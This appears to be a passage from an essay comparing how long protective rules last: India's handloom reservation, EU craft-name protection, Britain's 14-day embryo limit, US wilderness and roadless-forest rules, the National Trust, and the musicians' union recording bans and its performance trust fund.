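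India's *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* gave the government a stronger power to reserve articles for handlooms. The first order under it, in August 1986, covered 22 articles and dropped the exemption for small workshops. Power-loom owners and textile mills challenged it in court. The judges upheld it in 1993, noting among other things that power looms had kept multiplying despite the reservation orders in force since 1950. The court took this as evidence that reservation did not seriously threaten power looms. Their growth also suggests that the earlier orders had done little to restrain them.

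The government cut the list to 11 articles in 1996. Lok Sabha's *Handloom Articles* (2006), a ministerial answer to the lower house of India's parliament, sets them out:

- saris
- dhotis (cloths that men wrap round the waist and legs)
- towels and shoulder cloths
- lungis (a kind of wrapped skirt)
- bedspreads and furnishing fabrics
- durries (flat-woven rugs)
- dress material
- coarse woollen blankets
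- shawls and mufflers
- woollen tweed
- the chaddar and mekhala (wraps for the upper and lower body)

Only certain versions of each are reserved. A lungi, for example, is reserved only if it is at least 110 centimetres wide, with at least 64 lengthwise threads to the inch and a check or stripe in coloured yarn. A power-loom owner can apparently weave a slightly narrower or looser one legally. An inspector needs a ruler and a magnifying glass to tell whether a lungi is reserved, and an ordinary shopper would not know that the distinction exists.

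Officials have inspected a great many looms and found very few offences. The figures in the table come from that answer, from Lok Sabha's *Handloom Reservation Act* (2013) and from the Lokmat Times (2022).

| Period | Power looms inspected | Violations or police cases | Looms inspected per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 193,615 | 33 | about 5,900 |
| 2012–13 | 249,344 | 72 | about 3,500 |
| Three years and part of a fourth, to February 2022 | 1,114,667 | 218 | about 5,100 |

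If the inspections worked well, these numbers would mean that almost every power-loom owner obeyed the law. That is hard to believe given the 1974 report, since the commercial reasons for breaking the rule remain. The ministry set targets for the number of looms inspected, which rewards inspectors more for visiting looms than for finding violations. An owner can also change what a loom is weaving once the inspector has left. In 2005–06 there were 33 police cases and only 10 convictions, and the maximum fine was then 5,000 rupees per loom. Apparel Resources reports that a district official in Tamil Nadu has since quoted fines of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees, so the deterrent may have become stronger.

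Woollen tweed is on India's list, so the two systems protect much the same cloth. In the Hebrides, a maker has to satisfy an inspector before getting the Orb. Indian officials have to find offenders among hundreds of thousands of looms before the cloth reaches the market, where it can't be traced. India has moved some way towards the Scottish method with a Handloom Mark, and in August 2020 the government launched an app for customers to check the labels, according to Lok Sabha's *Synthetic Yarn/Mixed Fabric* (2024).

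However, a mark alone would probably not have achieved India's aim of protecting the livelihoods of millions of poor weavers. People who buy Harris Tweed will pay extra for its story, but somebody buying a cheap towel may not care who wove it. This difference in customers could explain part of the contrast between the two cases, along with the difference in checking.

All 11 articles were still reserved in 2024, so the law has formally lasted more than 25 years. But the available evidence suggests it has lost too much of its practical effect to count as durable.

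### Craft names in the European Union

The European Union has protected regional names for food and wine for decades. Since 1 December 2025, it has offered similar protection to crafts and industrial goods under Regulation 2023/2411. Producers of goods such as Murano glass or Donegal tweed can apply to register the name, usually through their national authority. The EU's Intellectual Property Office makes the final decision. Registration stops others from using or imitating the name throughout the EU.

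The product must come from a particular place and owe a quality, its reputation or another characteristic essentially to that place. At least one stage of production must happen there. This is less strict than the rule for Harris Tweed, which allows only the wool to come from outside.

The regulation protects the origin of goods, whether they are made by hand or on a production line. Handweaving will have legal protection only where producers write it into the *product specification*, the document that sets out how they make the goods. Producers may declare their own compliance with the specification, subject to checks by the authorities. Self-declaration is cheap for a small workshop, but it is weaker than having an inspector stamp every piece. The system is too new to say how well it will work. Anyone running a mark for human-made work would also have to choose between relying on makers'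 declarations and having inspectors watch the work.

### The 14-day limit on human embryos

A mark for handwoven cloth is based on a real difference, since somebody either wove the cloth by hand or did not. Human embryos, however, develop gradually, so any limit on how long scientists may grow one in the laboratory is partly arbitrary.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in 1978. Her birth raised the question of what scientists could do with embryos that nobody would implant. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research under licence, but only up to 14 days after fertilisation, with criminal penalties for going further.

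The committee chose a point just before the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. Once the streak has appeared, an embryo normally can no longer split into twins, so some people see this stage as the beginning of an individual. The committee admitted that no stage of development was more important than the others, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Three of its 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

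The proposal nearly failed. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for research, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990.

The Act forbids anyone to keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared. Spotting the streak takes a microscope and some judgement, and embryos develop at different speeds. Parliament therefore added that the streak counts as having appeared by the end of 14 days, excluding any time the embryo is frozen. An inspector can then check the limit from a laboratory's records, without needing an embryologist. Warnock later defended the number partly by saying that everyone can count to 14. Sports officials use the same kind of measurable limit when they restrict the size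 or weight of equipment.

For its first 26 years the limit was easy to obey, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and stopped because of the 14-day rule. The American team was following a convention among scientists, since no federal statute imposed the limit. So the rule did change behaviour once researchers could approach the limit, but it has only been tested since 2016.

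Pressure to extend the 14-day limit began almost at once. Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston called for a review in *Nature* the same month. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban on growing embryos past 14 days. It recommended public discussion, followed by case-by-case review in countries where the public and the law would allow the research. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days, which would need a vote in Parliament. Supporters want to study the third and fourth weeks, when the basic body plan and the first organs form and when some miscarriages and birth defects may originate. Later stages are easier to study, using tissue donated after abortions.

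Scientists have also made a substitute for embryos by coaxing stem cells into structures that resemble them, without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described one that looked much like a 14-day embryo. These models have no fertilisation date to count from, and British law does not clearly treat them as embryos, so the 14-day limit is still clear but whether it covers them is not. Under a voluntary British code of 2024, a committee reviews each project, and no single time limit applies to all of them.

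### Is a movable line already a surrender?

Opponents of an extension have a strong argument. The 14-day limit did not restrict scientists until they could grow embryos that long, and the request to double it came as soon as they could. If Parliament agrees, it is hard to see why 28 days should hold once somebody can grow an embryo for 27. On this view, a limit that is relaxed as soon as it restricts research offers little protection. Warnock was also cautious about an extension, partly because reopening the law would give opponents of all embryo research another chance to stop it.

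Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston reply that the 14-day rule was a compromise that made room for research while showing respect for people who objected to it, and was never meant to mark when an embryo acquires moral status. They argue that the parties to a compromise may renegotiate it. This is a fair reading of the Warnock report, but it will not satisfy those who accepted 14 days to reach a settlement and expected the other side to stick to it.

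Harris Tweed is some evidence that giving up one protection need not mean losing the rest. The Association dropped its hand-spinning requirement in 1934, and more than ninety years later weavers still make the cloth by hand at home. The hand-spinners did lose their protection. But keeping the original rule would have led to drift, in which a rule stays the same while its effects shrink. As mills spread, the mark would have covered less and less cloth until it protected hardly anyone.

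In 1934 the Association also replaced one easily checked rule with another. An inspector can see whether a weaver works by hand at home as easily as whether someone spun the yarn by hand. Moving the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 28 would also leave it just as easy to enforce, though it would protect embryos less. Replacing the number with a committee's judgement of each project would be a larger change, even if the committee started out strict, because people outside the laboratory could no longer tell for themselves whether scientists were keeping to the limit.

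## How hard the protection is to undo

Britain cannot extend the 14-day limit on embryo research without a vote in Parliament, but the American agency that set the speed limit on supersonic flight can replace it without a vote in Congress. A protection that is harder to undo ought to last longer. But many laws survive because nobody tries to repeal them, so it helps to know how long an ordinary law lasts before comparing legal forms.

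### How long laws last

The best evidence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, approval made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

Freitas-Groff used a *regression discontinuity design*, comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. He took votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50 per cent. Comparing all the proposals that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular proposals are more likely to pass and probably also more likely to last. But a measure with 50.5 per cent support is hardly more popular than one with 49.5 per cent, and bad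 weather on polling day might have reversed either result. If the two groups then have different histories, the likely cause is the vote itself.

After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly passed policies were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrowly failed ones. Most of the failed policies that became law did so within a few years or decades.

These figures imply that a protective law that narrowly passes has roughly an 80 per cent chance of being in force a century later. If it had narrowly failed, the chance would still have been about 40 per cent, because somebody might have tried again and won, so winning the vote adds about 40 percentage points. If winning never makes a law less likely to exist later, about half of the narrowly passed laws still in force after a century would have been in force by then even if they had lost the vote.

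The same figures give a rough value for *P* × *C*, the years of protection that can be credited to a campaign. If the gap stays above 40 points for the first century, a narrow win adds on average more than 0.4 × 100 = 40 years of protection in that time. Freitas-Groff notes that people who estimate the value of campaigns typically assume about five years. Individual wins vary widely, with some adding the whole century and others a year or two.

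The 40-point estimate is probably too high for many backlash laws, which often pass by large margins, as the food law of 1906 did. A very popular proposal would probably have passed sooner or later, so winning a particular vote makes less difference. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, which would reduce the estimate to about 30 points. But the comparison with narrowly failed policies understates what a campaign achieves if nobody else would have put the proposal forward, because some of those policies later became law when the same campaigners tried again. Allowing for this, he estimates that a successful campaign raises the later chance of having the policy by about 60 points.

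Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also used official forecasts of its effect on public finances. Neither measure predicted persistence, which suggests that laws don't last because they are too trivial to repeal. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern. However, proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so a single vote may matter less where politicians can bargain over the details.

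His data record whether a policy, or some version of it, is in place, but not how well anyone enforces it, so a law like India's reservation of cloth for handlooms could count as having survived. The figures are therefore better evidence about whether policies are repealed than about whether they are weakened in practice.

### Policy feedback and fading salience

One explanation for this persistence is policy feedback, which helped the FDA's food law win business support. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, traces this process in major American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation in 1978 lasted partly because new carriers entered the market and old ones rebuilt their route networks around it, so going back would have been expensive for almost everybody. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left no strong group with a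 reason to keep them out, and Congress soon added new ones.

Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS prefers an explanation based on "time-varying political interest", meaning changes in how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue (its salience). A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards normal, and few people care enough to reopen the matter. Laws that passed stay in place because nobody organises a repeal, and many failed proposals never come back.

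His data fit fading salience better. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built up support over time. Fading salience also explains more easily why narrow defeats last, since a law that never passed cannot create beneficiaries. But an average over 800 measures on varied subjects could hide some with strong feedback. Patashnik studied large national reforms that faced powerful enemies from the start, and such laws probably need organised supporters more than the typical state ballot measure does.

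Policies that drew more attention persisted less. Freitas-Groff measured attention by the amount of news coverage before the election campaign and by the number of people a policy directly affected. The effect was modest, but it suggests that laws passed in response to a backlash will last slightly less time than ordinary laws, because more people are likely to want to reopen them.

The loss of public interest that Downs describes hurts campaigners who have not yet won a law. Once they have one, the same loss of interest makes repeal less likely, although it may also lead officials to neglect enforcement, as they did with the Factory Act of 1802. But a timber company or an aircraft manufacturer will stay interested in a rule for as long as it costs the company money, so the protection then depends more on what the company would have to do to get the rule changed.

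### Roads, cars and the wilderness movement

The American national forests are a good place to compare agency orders with statutes, because the government has used both to protect similar land there.

Logging and mining helped prompt people to protect this land, but the historian Paul Sutter argues in *Driven Wild* (2002) that the modern wilderness movement began mainly as a reaction to cars and roads. Americans had about 8 million cars in 1920 and 23 million in 1930. Many drivers wanted to camp and fish in the mountains, and the government built roads to take them there. These roads threatened land that had stayed wild because it was hard to reach.

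Aldo Leopold, a forester in New Mexico, proposed keeping some large areas free of roads, and in 1924 the Forest Service set aside about 755,000 acres of the Gila National Forest. This was an administrative decision, so the Forest Service could also change it. Within about a decade it built a road through the area so that hunters could reach a deer herd that had grown too large.

In October 1934, a few foresters and planners attending a conference in Tennessee were arguing about wilderness on a drive into the country when they stopped the car and discussed founding an organisation. It became the Wilderness Society in 1935. The group particularly disliked the scenic highways the government was building along Appalachian ridges. They used cars themselves and wanted only to keep them out of certain places, so this technology backlash had a limited aim.

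### The Wilderness Act

The Forest Service protected more land by regulation in 1929 and 1939. After the Second World War, demand for timber rose, and the agency began moving the boundaries of protected areas. In 1957 it removed about 53,000 acres of forested valleys from the protected area around the Three Sisters mountains in Oregon. Howard Zahniser, who ran the Wilderness Society, had by then concluded that regulations did not protect land securely enough. He drafted a bill in 1956 and spent the next eight years revising it and finding votes.

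The Wilderness Act became law on 3 September 1964, after the Senate passed its version by 73 votes to 12 and the House passed its own by 373 to 1. It bans permanent roads and commercial enterprises in wilderness areas and, with some exceptions, motor vehicles, motorboats, aircraft landings and other mechanical transport. To get it passed, supporters agreed that ranchers could continue existing grazing, miners could file new claims until the end of 1983, and the president could still approve reservoirs.

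The Act initially protected 9.1 million acres. The system now covers nearly 112 million acres in more than 800 areas. About half of that land is in Alaska, where one 1980 law added 56 million acres.

One of the concessions helped the wilderness movement. Under the Senate's bill, new areas the president proposed would have become wilderness unless Congress objected. Wayne Aspinall, the chairman of the House committee in charge, insisted that Congress pass a law for every addition. This looked like a way to keep the system small, but it also meant that anyone who wanted a new area had to map it, recruit local supporters and persuade their representative. Many areas therefore entered the system with a group already organised to defend them, which is an example of policy feedback.

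The Act probably lasted for reasons besides its legal form. Much of the early wilderness was high, rocky land with little valuable timber, so few companies had much to gain from opening it. The bill also passed by 373 votes to 1, and such broad support would help any kind of protection last.

The history of particular places is better evidence, because the land and its timber stayed the same while its legal status changed. The Forest Service had protected the original 9.1 million acres under its own rules, which let it build the road through the Gila and redraw the Three Sisters boundary. Since 1964 the agency has not been able to make such changes on its own, and Congress has added far more land than it has removed. In 1978 Congress restored protection, this time by statute, to much of the land that had been removed from the Three Sisters area.

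### The Roadless Rule

Large parts of the national forests had no roads but were not legally wilderness. In January 2001, days before President Bill Clinton left office, the Forest Service adopted the Roadless Area Conservation Rule, which banned most road building and logging on 58.5 million acres. It protected more than six times as much land as the Wilderness Act had in 1964, and Congress did not have to vote on it.

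The next administration replaced the Roadless Rule's national restrictions in 2005 with a process that let state governors request their own rules, but a federal court reinstated the 2001 rule the following year. Another federal court blocked the rule twice before an appeals court upheld it in 2011. Idaho and Colorado negotiated their own versions, which is the main reason the national rule now covers about 45 million acres. In Alaska's Tongass National Forest, the first Trump administration lifted the restrictions in 2020 and the Biden administration restored them in 2023.

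The second Trump administration is trying to repeal the whole rule. The Forest Service's parent department, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), announced its intention on 23 June 2025, according to NACo's *U.S. Forest Service seeks comment on proposal to rescind 2001 Roadless Rule*. USDA published a first formal notice on 29 August 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment. It filed the proposal on 18 August 2026, arguing that each forest's ordinary planning process is a better way to manage the land because it can respond to local conditions (USDA, 2026).

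The main argument for repealing the Roadless Rule is wildfire risk. Officials told ABC News (*Trump admin moves to allow logging and construction in national forests*, 2026) that more than 40 per cent of the roadless areas have a high or very high wildfire hazard. Since 2014 the agency has thinned or otherwise treated only 5 per cent of those areas to reduce fuel. The rule may not be the reason so little was treated, because it allows cutting small trees to reduce fire risk, and work in remote country is expensive in any case. Roads also bring people, who start fires. Goldstein (2026) reports research linking more roads to more forest fires in *Republican push to rescind logging, road-building restrictions in national forests*.

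The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation oppose repeal, citing drinking water, old trees, wildlife and hunting. The Center for Western Priorities, a campaign group, counted more than 625,000 comments on the first notice and classed 99 per cent of them as opposed to repeal. Commenters are not a random sample of the public, and an agency must consider their arguments but need not follow the majority. The National Association of Counties supports repeal and wants separate guidance for each state.

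Comments on the proposal closed on 21 September. According to Goldstein's *A final push to overturn 'roadless rule' in national forests* (2026), the restrictions still applied to about 44 million acres in early December 2026, and Republicans were trying to overturn them before Democrats take control of Congress. They are also seeking a repeal by statute. In June a Senate committee voted 11–9 along party lines to add one to a bipartisan wildfire bill, according to The Mining Gazette's *Federal wildfire bill may repeal national forest 'roadless rule'* (2026).

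The Roadless Rule turned 25 in January 2026, so it has only just reached the age at which a protection can count as durable. It lasted that long partly because a US agency that wants to undo a rule must explain its reasons, study the environmental effects, take public comments and then defend the result in court. Almost a year and a half after announcing the repeal, a determined administration had not completed it. But the administration can repeal the rule without a vote in Congress, whereas opening a wilderness area to roads requires a majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 of the 100 senators.

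ABC News notes that repeal would not by itself authorise any road or logging project. A later administration could adopt a similar rule, but it could not easily restore the protection on land where roads had already been built.

### What Congress did to Hetch Hetchy

A statute does little to protect land if a majority wants it for something else. In 1890 Congress created Yosemite National Park in California, which included the Hetch Hetchy Valley. The naturalist John Muir considered that valley almost as fine as Yosemite Valley. San Francisco wanted to dam Hetch Hetchy for water. The Secretary of the Interior turned the city down in 1903, but the earthquake and fire of 1906 made its case much stronger, and a later secretary granted a permit in 1908.

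Muir and the Sierra Club campaigned against the dam for years with support from newspapers across the country, but they lost. In December 1913 the Senate voted 43 to 25 for the Raker Act, which allowed San Francisco to build the dam inside the national park, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it. The city finished the dam in 1923, and the valley has been under water ever since.

The dam's supporters had good arguments. A private company was supplying San Francisco's water, and reformers wanted a public supply with cheap public electricity. Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the Forest Service and a leading conservationist, supported the dam. The campaign to save the valley had many sympathisers, but few of them would have lost anything tangible from the flooding.

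The dam's water system now supplies about 2.7 million people in and around San Francisco. In 2012 the city's voters rejected, by more than three to one, a proposal to plan for draining the reservoir. Policy feedback can therefore also work against a protection, because people who come to depend on whatever replaced the protected thing have a reason to defend it.

The defeat also helped later campaigns. In the 1950s, when the government proposed a dam at Echo Park, inside Dinosaur National Monument on the border of Colorado and Utah, opponents used Hetch Hetchy as a warning. Congress dropped the Echo Park dam in 1956, and the coalition that had fought it then campaigned for the Wilderness Act.

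The 1956 law that left out Echo Park also stated that no reservoir built under it should enter a national park or monument. Congress then undermined this promise without repealing it. Water behind Glen Canyon Dam would reach Rainbow Bridge National Monument in Utah unless the government built barriers, and Congress repeatedly refused to pay for them. Environmental groups sued, but in 1973 a federal appeals court ruled against them, treating the refusals as a sign that Congress no longer intended to enforce the promise. The reservoir spread into the monument. A legislature can thus weaken a protection through spending bills, which attract less attention than a vote on repeal.

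### Protections that are harder to undo than a statute

In 1894, after logging in the Adirondack Mountains had alarmed people who depended on the region's rivers, New York voters approved a constitutional clause requiring that the state's forest preserve be "forever kept as wild forest lands". Two successively elected legislatures must approve any amendment to the clause, and voters must then accept it in a referendum.

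New Yorkers have amended the "forever wild" clause many times, but mostly to make narrow exceptions. In 1959 they allowed a motorway through the Adirondacks on condition that it took no more than 300 acres of the preserve. The clause did not keep cars out altogether, but the road's supporters had to specify the route and acreage and win a statewide vote, and the general rule still covers the rest of the preserve.

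The National Trust, a British charity that owns land and historic buildings, relies on a restriction on itself. Octavia Hill, Robert Hunter and Hardwicke Rawnsley founded it in 1895. Rawnsley, a Lake District clergyman, had helped defeat a planned railway that would have carried slate through one of the district's valleys. Such campaigns had to start again with every new scheme, but if a charity owned the land, a railway company would at least have to deal with an owner who didn't want to sell.

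However, an owner can change its mind or run short of money. The National Trust Act 1907 deals with this by letting the Trust declare land *inalienable*, after which it can never sell or mortgage the land or withdraw the declaration. If a public authority tries to buy inalienable land compulsorily and the Trust objects, the proposal has to go through a special procedure in Parliament, where a committee can hear the Trust's case.

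The Trust now owns about 250,000 hectares, most of it inalienable under the 1907 Act. Several generations after the founders, the Act still limits what their successors can do. A temporary majority on the council cannot sell this land to pay for repairs, so a developer has no reason to spend years trying to persuade the council to sell.

Inalienable land can still be changed in some ways. The Trust can lease it, and in the early 1980s it agreed to lease land at Bradenham in Buckinghamshire to the Ministry of Defence for an underground bunker. Angry members forced a special meeting in 1982, but the lease went ahead. Parliament could also repeal the 1907 Act or pass a law authorising a particular road or railway, as Congress did for the dam at Hetch Hetchy. No British legal form is completely safe from this, because one Parliament cannot bind the next.

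The National Trust owns the land it protects, which gives it an advantage that a stricter statute alone could not have provided. Its opponents have to overcome an owner whose purpose is to keep the land and which has several million members behind it, while opponents of a wilderness area or a roadless forest have to win over the government, which owns the land and may want the timber revenue. But the Trust can protect only what it buys or is given. The Roadless Rule covered more than ninety times as much land in 2001 as the Trust owns today, and the government did not have to buy any of it.

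### After a narrow defeat

If laws are so persistent, losing a close vote could be a serious setback. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examined this for local votes on land conservation in the United States, using the same method as Freitas-Groff.

Municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums on average, and passed about 0.28 more, than those that narrowly approved one. Defeated campaigners often try again, and when they do, they win slightly more than half the time.

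This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that many narrowly defeated policies later become law but most do not. The extra wins make up for less than a third of the original defeats, if each later measure is worth as much as the one that failed. A later measure may be worth less if campaigners ask for a smaller sum to win over doubtful voters.

Delay also matters more for land than for many other kinds of protection. A state that adopts a food law ten years late can still inspect next year's food, but by the time a town votes to buy open land, the land may already have houses on it.

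## Who pays for upkeep: musicians and recorded sound

Some protections, unlike a town's one-time purchase of open land, need money every year, and whoever provides it can stop. One answer is to fund them with a levy on sales of the technology. The income should grow as the technology spreads, and nobody has to ask voters for money again. The American musicians' union is a good test of this idea because it fought recorded music first by appealing to the public and later by charging a levy.

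### The campaign against "canned music"

Cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films until sound films arrived in the late 1920s. An orchestra of 15 cost a cinema $46,800 a year in wages, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), while sound equipment for a large house cost $15,000 at most. The equipment paid for itself in about four months, not counting running costs. In 1929 theatres still employed more than 19,000 musicians, who earned almost $1 million a week between them. By 1934 only about 4,100 had theatre jobs, while recording soundtracks created about 200 jobs.

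Some branches of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) wanted members to refuse to record. The union's president, Joseph Weber, thought nobody could block a technology permanently, and he feared that the film companies would hire the best players away from the union. He tried to win over audiences instead. Starting in late 1929, the union bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines for cartoons and articles ridiculing mechanical music. In them, the union said little about jobs and argued that "canned music" debased the art. Readers could cut out a coupon to join a Music Defense League, and the union received more than three million coupons.

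The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. Leiter thinks it slowed the loss of theatre jobs a little, but cinema owners cared about costs and ignored the coupons. Signing a coupon was free and did not commit the signer to avoiding sound films, so the coupons gave cinemas no reason to keep their orchestras. Pickets and a sit-in at New York cinemas in 1936 and 1937 also won nothing lasting.

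### The recording ban of 1942–44

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch and became national president in 1940, cared less about whether recordings debased music. He objected that musicians were making the product that replaced them. "The iceman didn't create the refrigerator," he said in a speech quoted in *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016). Making the recordings also gave musicians a power that handloom weavers had lacked, because the record companies could not make new records without them.

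The union first tried to control how people used records by having companies mark them for home use only. A court decision in 1940 left radio stations free to play any record they had bought. Petrillo then turned to the companies, and on 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making records, except some for the government and the armed forces.

He first told the union's convention that recording could continue if the companies guaranteed that people would play the records only at home. In February 1943 he proposed a fee on every record, which would go into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to pay for musicians they had never employed.

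The ban held because the union controlled nearly all professional instrumentalists. A member who broke it faced expulsion and would lose work in the hotels, clubs and orchestras where most players earned their living. The British musicians' union blocked exports of records to America. When the companies recorded singers backed by choirs imitating instruments, Petrillo warned the leading singers to stop, and they did.

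Public opinion was strongly against Petrillo. In a 1942 Gallup poll, 73 per cent wanted the government to take legal action to stop him, and 12 per cent did not. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law, but the courts dismissed the case because it concerned a labour dispute. In June 1944 the National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work. In a telegram that October, President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to obey: "What you regard as your loss will certainly be your country's gain." Petrillo refused because most companies had already signed and he did not want to offer better terms to those that had held out. Roosevelt had said he would not seize the industry, because the strike was not harming the war effort enough.

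Competition between the companies ended the strike. At first the ban did them little harm, because they had stockpiled recordings and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press. Decca signed in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out, partly because they had ties to radio networks and feared that the union would demand similar payments from the networks next. Then shellac supplies improved, and Decca was recording almost all the new songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor to record for Decca too. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in in November 1944, more than 27 months after the strike began.

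The fee ran from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, with 2.5 per cent on more expensive records. About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay it. By the end of 1947 they had contributed about $4.5 million, and the union spent almost all of it on free concerts at places like schools and veterans' hospitals. Leiter counts nearly 19,000 performances. They provided about 450,000 single engagements, or roughly $10 per engagement.

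The ban succeeded with far less public support than the advertising campaign had, but the union had to give up one of its main aims, which was to get radio stations to use fewer records and hire more musicians. The settlement did not affect the stations at all. Leiter estimates that 80 per cent of records went to homes, 19 per cent to jukeboxes and 1 per cent to radio stations. The levy therefore fell mainly on home records, which the union had never much minded, and hardly at all on the broadcasts that were taking work from musicians.

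### Why the first fund became unlawful

Petrillo had also kept school orchestras off network radio, including one from a children's music camp in Michigan, which infuriated many members of Congress. In 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which stopped the union from making stations pay for standby musicians. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 dealt with union funds in general. Section 302 made it a crime for employers to give money to a representative of their own employees, with an exception for welfare funds that employers and unions controlled equally and that benefited the contributing companies' employees.

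The musicians' fund did not qualify because the union alone controlled it and much of the money went to people who had never worked for a record company. In *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum*, a ruling on the fund's successor, Judge Edward Gignoux (1959) wrote that Congress had objected to funds that union officials could spend as they liked without having to account for the money.

The companies stopped paying at the end of 1947, and on 1 January 1948 the musicians stopped recording again. This time the companies had larger stockpiles. The union drafted a new agreement. Under it, the companies would pay an independent trustee who could not represent any union. The trustee would spend the money on free public concerts, hiring musicians at union rates whether or not they belonged to the union. The companies would consider the plan only if their lawyers, the Justice Department and a leading Republican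 approved it. They sent it to Senator Robert Taft, the main author of the Act, who replied the same day that it did not break the law. The two sides signed on 14 December 1948.

The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had once negotiated against the union on behalf of broadcasters. Petrillo told them that if they approved of Rosenbaum, so did he. Shareholders later sued to stop the payments, but Gignoux ruled in 1959 that Rosenbaum was independent and the trust was lawful.

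In practice the union gave up control of the money but kept most of the benefit. Its branches recommended concerts to the trustee, and less than 2 per cent of the payments to musicians in the first decade went to non-members. The union could also enforce the levy by suspending its labour contract with any company that stopped paying the trustee. The companies pay into the Music Performance Trust Fund, as the trust became known, because they have signed contracts with a union whose members they want to hire, although no statute requires anyone to support the fund.

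### The fund's income since 1948

The fund received $270,000 in its first year, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*, which also gives figures for 2004. The table's averages for the first decade come from Gignoux's totals, and its income figures since 2012 come from the tax filings in Civic Intelligence's *Music Performance Trust Fund*. The recent concert numbers come from the Music Performance Trust Fund's *2023-24 Annual Report* and *2024-2025 Annual Report* (both 2025). From 2012 on, each year in the table ends in April.

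| Year | Income | Free concerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–58, yearly average | about $2.3 million | about 14,700 |
| 2004 | not known (musicians earned $10 million) | 11,000 |
| 2012 | $2.15 million | not known |
| 2016 | $0.88 million | not known |
| 2023 | $5.38 million | 4,040 |
| 2024 | $5.95 million | 4,824 |
| 2025 | $5.97 million | 4,728 |

Wolf recounts in *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts…?* that the fund's income rose when people replaced their vinyl records with CDs, then collapsed when downloading and piracy cut into CD sales. A new agreement then brought in money from streaming, and income grew almost sevenfold between 2016 and 2025.

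This recovery shows how a levy can avoid drift. A fee on discs alone would have shrunk towards nothing, but the union and the companies renegotiate their contract every few years and can update its terms each time. The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026) still uses the term "phonograph record", but defines it to include streaming and any similar future device. That contract, which the two sides had extended to 31 July 2026, still obliged companies to pay into the trust.

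However, the fund's income has not kept up with the industry's revenue. The record companies' trade body, the RIAA, reports US wholesale revenue of $11.5 billion for 2025. The companies paid the fund about $5.7 million that year, or roughly 0.05 per cent of that revenue. In the 1940s they paid about 1 per cent of the retail price. Consumer prices have risen about twelvefold since the mid-1950s, so the fund's income in 2025 was worth about a fifth of its average in the first decade.

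### The recording musicians' revolt

One reason for the smaller share is that recording musicians wanted the money themselves. Jay Berliner, a New York session musician, argues in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) that they had gone without recording work for about a third of the 1940s, yet the royalties they won went to others. He says most recipients earned their living outside music, and quotes a 1956 magazine article reporting that the fund had divided $2,080,000 among 179,000 people in a year, an average of $11.60 each.

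The way the union divided its first fund supports part of this complaint. Most branches got $10.43 for every member. The three largest got that amount for their first 5,000 members and only $2 for each additional member. Many musicians in the big cities suspected Petrillo was buying the votes of small branches at union conventions. Leiter, writing before the revolt, thought the leaders had sincerely tried to create work.

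In the late 1950s a group of Los Angeles musicians sued the union and formed a rival, the Musicians Guild of America, which won the right to negotiate for some film and television musicians. In 1961 Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, persuaded the rebels to return by promising them half of the money due to the trust fund. The union paid $3.5 million to settle the lawsuits. Half the levy now went to a separate fund for musicians who had played on the records. ProPublica's *Sound Recording Special Payments Fund* lists that fund's 2023 revenue as $14.2 million, more than twice the trust fund's income.

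The recording musicians were right that the trust fund poorly compensated those who had lost work. A payment of $11.60 could not replace a theatre job, and some recipients, such as a dentist who played the trumpet at weekends, had not lost such a job. But the recording musicians' claim to all the money was weaker. A few hundred players had well-paid studio work partly because recordings had put thousands of others out of work, and those others had also refused to record during the strikes. The division of 1961 was a reasonable compromise, and it probably helped the trust fund survive, because musicians with the power to stop recording had less reason to attack it.

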